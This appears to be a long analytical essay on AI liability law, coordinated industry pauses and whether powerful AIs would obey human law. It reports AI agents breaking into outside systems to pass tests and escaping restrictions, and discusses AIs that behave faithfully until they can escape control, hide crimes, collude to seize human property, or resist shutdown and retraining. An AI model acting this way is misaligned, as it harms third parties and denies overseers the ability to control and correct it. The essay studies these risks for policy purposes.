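Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond the victim's loss. Weil would use them to charge suppliers for risks they took that didn't materialise. In his example, a drug company puts an AI in charge of a clinical trial. The AI can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some fall ill from the drug and sue. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the company had released an AI that would deceive people to achieve its goal, and the company couldn't have been sure that the harm would be so limited.

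The court would estimate how much uninsurable risk the company had created. It would also consider how much lower that risk would have been if the company had taken the precautions that would have prevented this harm. If an AI gave a customer the wrong opening hours, fixing the fault would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the court would award no extra damages.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the fault has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first, the court should charge the supplier $10 billion for that accident, so that the expected charge is also $1 billion. The supplier then has as much reason to fix the fault as if it could pay for the catastrophe. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 0.1 percent, the court would have to charge $1 trillion, which no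 supplier could pay.

For Weil, the limit depends on how many such warning shots there are for every uninsurable catastrophe. If there are a thousand, punitive damages can deal with harms up to a thousand times the largest sum that anyone can insure, or $10 trillion with a $10 billion policy. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. Punitive damages barely work for the firm in the earlier example, with its 1 percent risk of $10 trillion in harm. Even if a smaller accident were certain to come first, the right award would be $100 billion, which is everything the firm has.

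Juries would have to estimate these risks. In Weil's example, the risk that a system kills a million people is 0.01 percent, and the risk that it wipes out humanity is a hundred times smaller. That comes to 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million per death. If the jury believes an expert who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred million, the figure drops to $1.8 billion. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. This would be true if suppliers could pay every award. But suppose half of juries would award nothing and half would award $200 billion. The average award would be $100 billion, but a firm worth $100 billion would pay only $50 billion on average.

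American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed the victim's actual loss. Weil says the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago for using punitive damages to make up for harms that never reach a court, and that courts did not take their advice. He doesn't expect them to take his either, and puts more hope in state legislatures, which can change the recklessness requirement by statute.

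### A disaster without a warning

The most serious objection to both schemes is that an AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to avoid small, visible offences beforehand. Weil himself describes a system that would serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. The first harm would then be the catastrophe, and nobody could sue over it afterwards. Suppliers might also make things worse by training away small, embarrassing failures without fixing their cause.

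Weil replies that an AI may have narrow goals and not mind being caught once it has achieved them. It may also overestimate its chances of success, or act early because it expects its developers to change its goals if it waits. He adds that the law can work even if no accident happens, as long as suppliers believe one is likely. But he accepts that some kinds of failure may have no near misses. If warning shots are rare, he thinks governments may need something like the approval process for new drugs.

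The incidents of 2026 are modest evidence for his view, because the break-ins became known while the damage was still limited. But the models were trying to pass tests, so the incidents show little about an AI that had a reason to wait.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose. Someone whose bank password an AI helped steal may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. Harm to elections or to public information seldom gives any one person a claim. Weil agrees about elections, and adds that liability won't lead firms to fund safety research whose benefits go mostly to other firms. He still regards liability as the better main tool, because he doesn't believe legislators know what a safe AI would require.

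Which side of this disagreement is stronger depends partly on the type of failure. A regulator can require a precaution already known to be good, such as monitoring agents during dangerous tests, before anyone is harmed. If nobody knows a good precaution, a rule would have to be either a ban or a guess, and Weil's argument is stronger. Regulation and liability can operate together as long as following the rules doesn't excuse a supplier from liability. But California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let suppliers have their models certified by state-approved private bodies, and a certificate would have given them a defence in suits over injury or property damage. That defence would have encouraged suppliers to submit to inspection, but it would also have given them less reason to fix anything the inspectors missed.

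### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Liability deters people who have money and whom a court can find. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review paper by O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and three colleagues, describes a user who meets neither condition. In its hypothetical story, set in 2028, a criminal gang has an AI agent pose as a person in an online chat about cryptocurrency. A 16-year-old boy boasts in the chat that his $1,000 investment is now worth more than $100,000. The agent identifies him, makes fake pornography of him, and threatens to send it to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent of his holdings. He pays, and the agent passes the money to the gang through a service that hides where it came from.

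Every step is already a crime, and the gang is liable for the harm, but the boy doesn't know whom to sue. He might sue the agent's supplier, but it would probably argue that the gang's crime broke the chain of responsibility, and it might win.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that serves the user's interests, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In some ways it would be a better accomplice than a human. It wouldn't testify in exchange for a shorter sentence, its memory could be erasable, and it might hide its crimes from its user so that the user could deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for such agents because, although few people want one that extorts money from children, many might not mind one that broke the law in small ways for them.

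O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to design law-following agents, which would keep to those duties and refuse users' orders to violate them. The duties would come from the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, not every regulation, and agents could still take some legal risks. Current models can read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, as earlier writers assumed. An agent could consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear.

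Placing legal duties on an AI agent would also help people sue its owner. An employer is liable for an employee's act under the usual rule only if the act was a legal wrong. If an AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, its owner can't be liable under that rule. Many offences also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and people disagree about whether an AI intends anything. O'Keefe and colleagues see several ways to handle this but don't choose among them.

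They consider the case strongest for governments. Officials often have legal immunity, so the prospect of damages does little to restrain them. They are restrained by their need for other people's help. A president who wants an opponent murdered needs people to carry out the order, and those people may refuse, but AI henchmen would obey. Someone would therefore have to show that an AI agent follows the law before a government office could use it. Outside government, fines and damages might be enough to discourage people from making or using henchmen, and technical controls could keep henchmen off large computing systems.

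Such a demonstration would be difficult. If failures are as rare as the break-ins Anthropic found in its records, an agent could pass thousands of trials and still break the law once in use. Being able to read the law isn't enough either, since one of OpenAI's agents described its attack as arguably unauthorised and went ahead. A criminal who can download an open-weight model can also try to train the refusals out of it. Preventing such misuse would depend largely on the controls on computing power, which are least effective against small models. The proposal therefore looks more promising for governments and large companies, which buy from known suppliers and keep records, than for gangs like the one in the story.

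Protection from harm also depends on the laws being good. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically made law is a more legitimate standard for AIs than values chosen by a company. But in a dictatorship, an agent that faithfully followed the law would help enforce the dictator's decrees.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone furthest towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based services. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and removes the old €500 threshold for property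 claims.

The law also helps claimants prove their case. If a supplier fails to disclose relevant documents, the court will presume that its product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. A supplier also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update (The Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). This rule suits AI products because they can change every few weeks.

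Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive applies to products on the market, whereas OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The directive also exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU has kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may depart from it under strict conditions. A supplier whose AI failed in a completely new way would have an obvious reason to use that defence.

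Each country also has to pass its own version. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts (Mondaq, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The European Commission had planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 amid worries about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

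### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot's design to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case can't resolve the question.

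In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated. The suits allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, but the claimants blame how the product was designed to behave more than any particular statement it made. A similar argument has worked against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, reasoning that the law shielding websites from liability for users' posts didn't protect the companies' own design choices. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* warns that higher courts may disagree, and that judges may see language models differently.

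Several suits over harm to people other than the user test Hanson's fifth premise most directly. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him. Adams's estate has sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's has sued in federal court. In April 2026 a judge allowed both suits to continue, but he ruled only on whether they could run side by side, not on who was at fault (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

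OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether it should have foreseen the crimes. Courts often excuse a company when a third party misuses its product in a way the company couldn't have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly warned of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may now hear many of the same claims. A supplier can avoid this kind of liability by making its products safer, but also by claiming less about their safety.

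The eight states also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. By August, more than a dozen attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents about the incident. A court may not need strict liability to hold OpenAI liable. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated negligence with a similar hypothetical, in which a company tests how well its model can write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and does widespread damage. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law for failing to contain it.

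OpenAI's position is arguably worse than the imaginary company's. Its staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and it left its monitor off during the tests. OpenAI has since begun using the monitor in such tests, so a future victim would have to point to something else it should have done.

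## Can competing suppliers slow down together?

Courts mostly deal with one supplier at a time, after it has done harm, so they are much less useful if the danger comes from the speed of the whole industry. If AI began to improve faster than anyone could test it, every supplier might want all of them to slow down for six months. Each might still continue at full speed, because a supplier that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and leaves most of the danger in place. Nobody in Hanson's scenario is in charge of all the suppliers, so slowing them all down would require either an agreement among them or a government order.

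### A pause among four suppliers

Suppose four equal suppliers are each deciding whether to pause. A supplier that pauses loses 3 in sales and competitive position. Its pause also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 1 to each of the four, including itself. Each pause therefore gives the group a net gain of 1. The table shows what a single supplier ends up with.

| Rivals that pause | If it pauses too | If it carries on |
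|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 3 |

Each supplier gets 2 more by carrying on than by pausing, whatever its rivals do. All four therefore carry on and get 0, although each would get 1 if they all paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. A penalty of more than 2 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of those that carried on, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

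The example leaves out a supplier's fear of disaster for itself. If its managers thought a pause would spare their own company a disaster, and valued that at more than 3, they would pause whatever their rivals did. The example also assumes that suppliers decide only once. Suppose instead that they choose again every few months, and that all of them stop pausing for good once anyone cheats. Pausing then earns 1 in every round, while cheating earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, so a supplier that expects more than three rounds does better by pausing. This works only if rivals notice the cheating and one round of it doesn't give the cheater a lead that nobody can close.

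### Pauses and releases in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The four-supplier example suggests that the lead matters because a supplier that is far ahead can stop for a while and stay in front, so it loses less by pausing.

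On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this work should start early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will either fail or have to use much worse methods.

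Some suppliers did stop parts of their work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused again after more cases of agents getting past their restrictions, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

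The simple example predicts none of these pauses. Both companies were most likely afraid for themselves, since agents that break into other firms can also break into their maker's systems, as OpenAI's agents had done. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that suppliers act when their own mistakes hurt them. But that gives a supplier a reason to stop only until it has fixed its own fault, not to wait because the industry as a whole is moving too fast.

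On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for that second kind of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that suppliers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as OpenAI's had behaved but was more capable. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) complains that he does not explain how he reached this forecast.

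Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier supplier would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. With their governments' help, suppliers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

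*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. The rivals who agreed had accepted the least demanding part of the plan, because evaluators don't slow a supplier down unless somebody acts on what they find.

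On 29 September six companies, including those of all four men, signed an accord at the White House. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Meanwhile, the releases continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google might well have released them on the same dates if nobody had paused. But customers who were tired of waiting for OpenAI could switch to another supplier, and the risk of losing customers this way discourages a supplier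 from pausing alone.

Anthropic then accepted some of that cost by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, saying that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American suppliers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent that day, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what it will cost.

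The delay also partly answers *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason. One supplier did slow down by itself, for six weeks, but the four-supplier example gives no reason to expect a supplier to do much more than that unless its rivals also slow down.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, America's main competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that if competitors simply agree to produce less, courts treat the agreement as illegal without asking what effect it had. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to improve models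 more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less. Suppliers that jointly funded safety research but each set their own timetable would be in a much stronger legal position.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal website, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, because suppliers have a great deal to gain by breaking it. But the more precisely competitors write down when they will keep products off the market, the more their pause resembles a cartel. In the four-supplier example, a joint pause earns each supplier only 1, so they would be better off without the agreement if signing it exposed each of them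 to more than 1 in expected fines and damages.

A supplier may still lawfully slow down in the hope that others will follow. The law firm Duane Morris quotes a 2015 appeal court opinion that a firm may raise its price, expecting competitors to do the same, as long as it hasn't communicated with them about it. The same reasoning should apply to a slower release schedule. It is less clear whether it applies to chief executives who answer one another's essays in public. A lawsuit filed by 21 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development, and alleges that this may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Google's autumn releases would be hard to reconcile with such an agreement.

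AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing law already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

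Kanter is probably right about much of what suppliers might want to do together. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and AI suppliers could use the same approach to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But that guidance does not settle whether suppliers may agree on release dates or on how capable their models should be. A company could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to such a plan. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance of this kind. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

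### Turning a promise into a rule

If a law slows every supplier down, they don't need to agree with each other, which removes most of the antitrust problem. The law would also cover companies that had refused to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that suppliers must meet before they go further. Under this plan, the government could block a model's training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day. Suppliers would share a limit on how far AI may get ahead of people and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

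Such a law would work much like a licence. A supplier would have to show that a model met the standard, auditors would check the evidence, and an agency could refuse permission. In the four-supplier example, the auditors would raise the chance of catching a cheat, and the agency's power to block a model would be the penalty. If auditors caught nine cheats in ten, the penalty would need to be only slightly more than 2.2 to deter cheating.

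The speed limit would bar a new frontier model from helping to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. However quickly the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helped to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year. People and older models could continue their research during the wait.

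Inspectors could check some of these rules more easily than others. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. A model that quietly helps a few researchers with their next design leaves traces mainly in the company's own records, so inspectors would need access to those. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that suppliers have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a supplier could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little.

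Evaluators may have reasons to be lenient as well. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client will be reluctant to lose that client. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to the government. Paying evaluators from a public fund, financed by a levy on all suppliers, would reduce the conflict of interest.

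Critics also say that the rules would protect the largest suppliers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and small ones can't. The burden would indeed be uneven, since an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a supplier with $20 billion in sales and all the revenue of one with $20 million. If the cost drove smaller suppliers out, it would weaken Hanson's premise that customers can choose among many. Congress could exempt small suppliers, but small models that anyone can download and modify are also dangerous in their own ways.

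The gain to Anthropic that makes critics suspicious doesn't show that the rules are bad. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom and still objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei would not let a supplier escape liability by complying with the new law, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter ones. Both positions count against the simplest claim of regulatory capture, because a company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite.

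### Should there be a moratorium?

Amodei's plan would let suppliers keep building stronger models, while a moratorium would stop them for a fixed time or until someone showed it was safe to resume. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts expect that Amodei's more modest rules will not stop the most dangerous advances.

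Hanson opposed the moratorium proposed in 2023 largely because he thought it came too early, before there were concrete problems to work on. Amodei agrees that 2023 was too early. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. But he thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

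Hanson's reasoning now partly supports a slowdown. Suppliers have specific faults to investigate, such as agents that attack outsiders to pass a test, and have found some faults faster than they could fix them. His reasoning also counts against a permanent ban, because researchers would have no newer systems to learn from. Hanson could reply that heavy damages for near misses would slow suppliers down where they were taking risks, and no regulator would have to choose the right speed for everyone.

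Supporters of a moratorium doubt that visible faults will always come before the disaster. If AI has a threshold like the critical mass of uranium, people might find it only by crossing it. Stopping early would then be worth a great deal, even if the evidence of danger looked thin. But this argument could be made at any date, and it would have justified stopping in 2023, when, by Amodei's account, people would have learned little from the extra time. The argument becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the research on AI, because that is the most plausible way for such a threshold to arise.

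Delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A moratorium could also make progress jump instead of advancing in the small steps on which Hanson relies. If suppliers kept buying chips during a two-year ban on training, they could start far larger training runs on the day it ended. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting chips as well, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

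Foreign suppliers are a problem for any of these plans. If the example had a fifth supplier, in a country the law doesn't reach, the original four would still get 1 each by pausing, while the fifth would get 4 without pausing. Pausing would remain worthwhile for the four until each lost more than 1 in business or power to the fifth. Amodei estimates that American suppliers are usually at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed the American suppliers by the full 90 days. He would therefore combine the waiting period with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to lengthen the lead.

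Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters because China's absence is a reason to negotiate, whereas the loss of AI's benefits would be a reason to refuse a pause even if China agreed. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit how fast either country's suppliers may go. To agree on such a limit, each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

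## Would AIs stronger than people keep to human law?

Damages, audits and waiting periods work only if people can enforce them. Hanson's scenario also covers a later period, when AIs are far more capable than people and could ignore a court. He thinks people could still live well then if AIs kept to a law that protected everyone's property.

Hanson made this case in 2009, when he advised people to prefer law to values in thinking about future robots. He asked them to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they would look for people they liked, low prices and protection from theft and violence, rather than read surveys of the inhabitants' moral opinions. Hanson thinks people should judge AIs the same way. Until AIs are vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such AIs make good trading partners.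 Later, when people have little to offer, they should mainly want AIs to respect their property. If AIs use the same law with people as among themselves, Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

Katja Grace, who has since surveyed thousands of AI researchers about AI's future, replied that the right kind of shared values would be worth far more than trade. An AI that wanted people to be happy would try to help them, whereas two people who each want pleasure for themselves share a taste without doing anything for each other. She compared what someone gains by trading with the world economy to what he would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing him.

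In practice, though, Grace agreed with Hanson that law deserved more attention, because people can check whether an AI keeps a rule much more easily than whether it has good values. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by society's values. She made an exception for a single AI that takes control of everything almost at once, since nobody but its programmer would then have any say. The exception seems too narrow. Spotting a broken rule helps only if somebody can respond, so several AIs that were together beyond anyone's control would pose the same problem.

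### Fear of being next

Hanson points out that anyone who joins one violent grab has to worry about becoming the victim of the next. This would still apply even if people couldn't punish AIs.

A calculation shows how strong that worry has to be to keep an AI from joining a seizure of people's wealth. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each own 8 percent of the world's wealth, and people own the remaining 20 percent. If the AIs take everything people have and share it equally, each ends up with 10 percent. But the seizure also creates some chance that an AI will later lose everything in the same way. If an AI puts that chance at 20 percent, its expected share after joining is 80 percent of 10 percent, or 8 percent, which is what it already has. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth will therefore refuse to join if it thinks the chance is higher than 20 percent.

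If people owned 60 percent of the world's wealth, the chance that a seizure would fail would have to be higher than 60 percent to deter the AIs. If people owned 2 percent, a chance above 2 percent would be enough. On these assumptions, people are safer owning a small share of the world's wealth than most of it, and they are in most danger when AIs are already stronger than people but not yet rich. Damage from fighting and disruption would make a seizure less attractive. If it destroyed a tenth of all wealth, a chance of failure of about 11 percent would deter the AIs in the original example.

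### The city ruled by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would have this worry. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they aren't sure that there will be several AIs of similar ability. Even if there are, they expect those AIs to respect one another's property but not ours. Similarly, someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief and refuse to do business with him.

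AIs may also be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. They might jointly build another AI to look after their shared interests. People couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If the ten AIs could verify that they would take only from people, each would see almost no chance of being the next target. They would then gain from seizing people's property even if people owned very little.

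Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They own most of the property, and the humans have to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, even though nobody could say exactly when they would take it or what government they would set up.

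Hanson's retiree and these mice are both weak owners among stronger neighbours, but the retiree is much safer because other people would suffer if he lost his property. He may be a foreigner who can't vote, but he keeps his savings in the same banks and companies as everyone else, so a government that confiscated them would frighten every other saver. In the city, nobody else's property depends on the mice's, so the humans could abolish mouse property without worrying about their own.

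Unlike mice, people can read a contract, hire a lawyer and complain. But the retiree has protections that people might lack among AIs. The police and judges who protect him are human beings no cleverer than he is, and most of them expect to retire one day, whereas no AI expects to become a human. People's property would be safest if it were hard to separate from AIs' own claims, for example if AIs and people held shares in the same companies under the same rules. It would be much less safe if AIs kept separate accounts with one another and could cut people off without disrupting those accounts.

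### Would AI factions keep their human allies?

Disagreements among AIs might also protect people, since one faction could gain by defending them against another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in reply to Hanson that such alliances wouldn't last. He expects each AI faction to have human followers at first, perhaps won over with false promises. People and most of the AIs might join forces to defeat one dangerous AI. But as AIs gain power, he expects people to contribute less to their own side, and a faction might fight better if it didn't have to avoid harming them. He thinks each faction would eventually discard its human allies because they hindered it more than they helped.

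Kokotajlo compares this with European colonisation. The European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them. A native nation that signed treaties and relied on the balance of power among Europeans would have made a disastrous mistake. Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He argued that people will build AIs, and that each will start out working for a particular owner within human society.

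Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island that is impossible to invade. From 1500 its inhabitants hire European craftsmen and servants but forbid themselves to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. The Atlanteans originally chose the terms, and the change was gradual, but Kokotajlo thinks they would lose control long before 1800.

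Colonial history shows that rivals can respect one another's claims while ignoring everyone else's, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to do. It is a weaker guide to who would side with whom, because Europeans arrived with their own governments, languages and laws, whereas AIs will start with ours. Kokotajlo also expects AIs to combine because they may have similar aims, either because they are copies of one model or because their makers trained them in similar ways. This is more worrying for Hanson's scenario. If a hundred companies ran on three suppliers' models, their AIs might form only three factions.

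### Why each side might attack

Punishment deters only those who have something to lose, and an AI has nothing of its own because the law treats it as property. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes a violent conflict more likely.

They consider AIs that can make long-term plans and are partly misaligned. An AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 percent, so the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will help the owner. An AI that killed one executive would still face everyone else, so if it attacks at all, it has reason to make sure that people can never threaten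 it again. People likewise have reason to make sure that the AI can never threaten them again.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". People can attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The table shows what the AIs get, then what people get, under three sets of laws.

| What happens | Present law | AIs have a right not to be deleted | AIs can make contracts, own property and sue |
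|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only AIs attack | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 5,000 |
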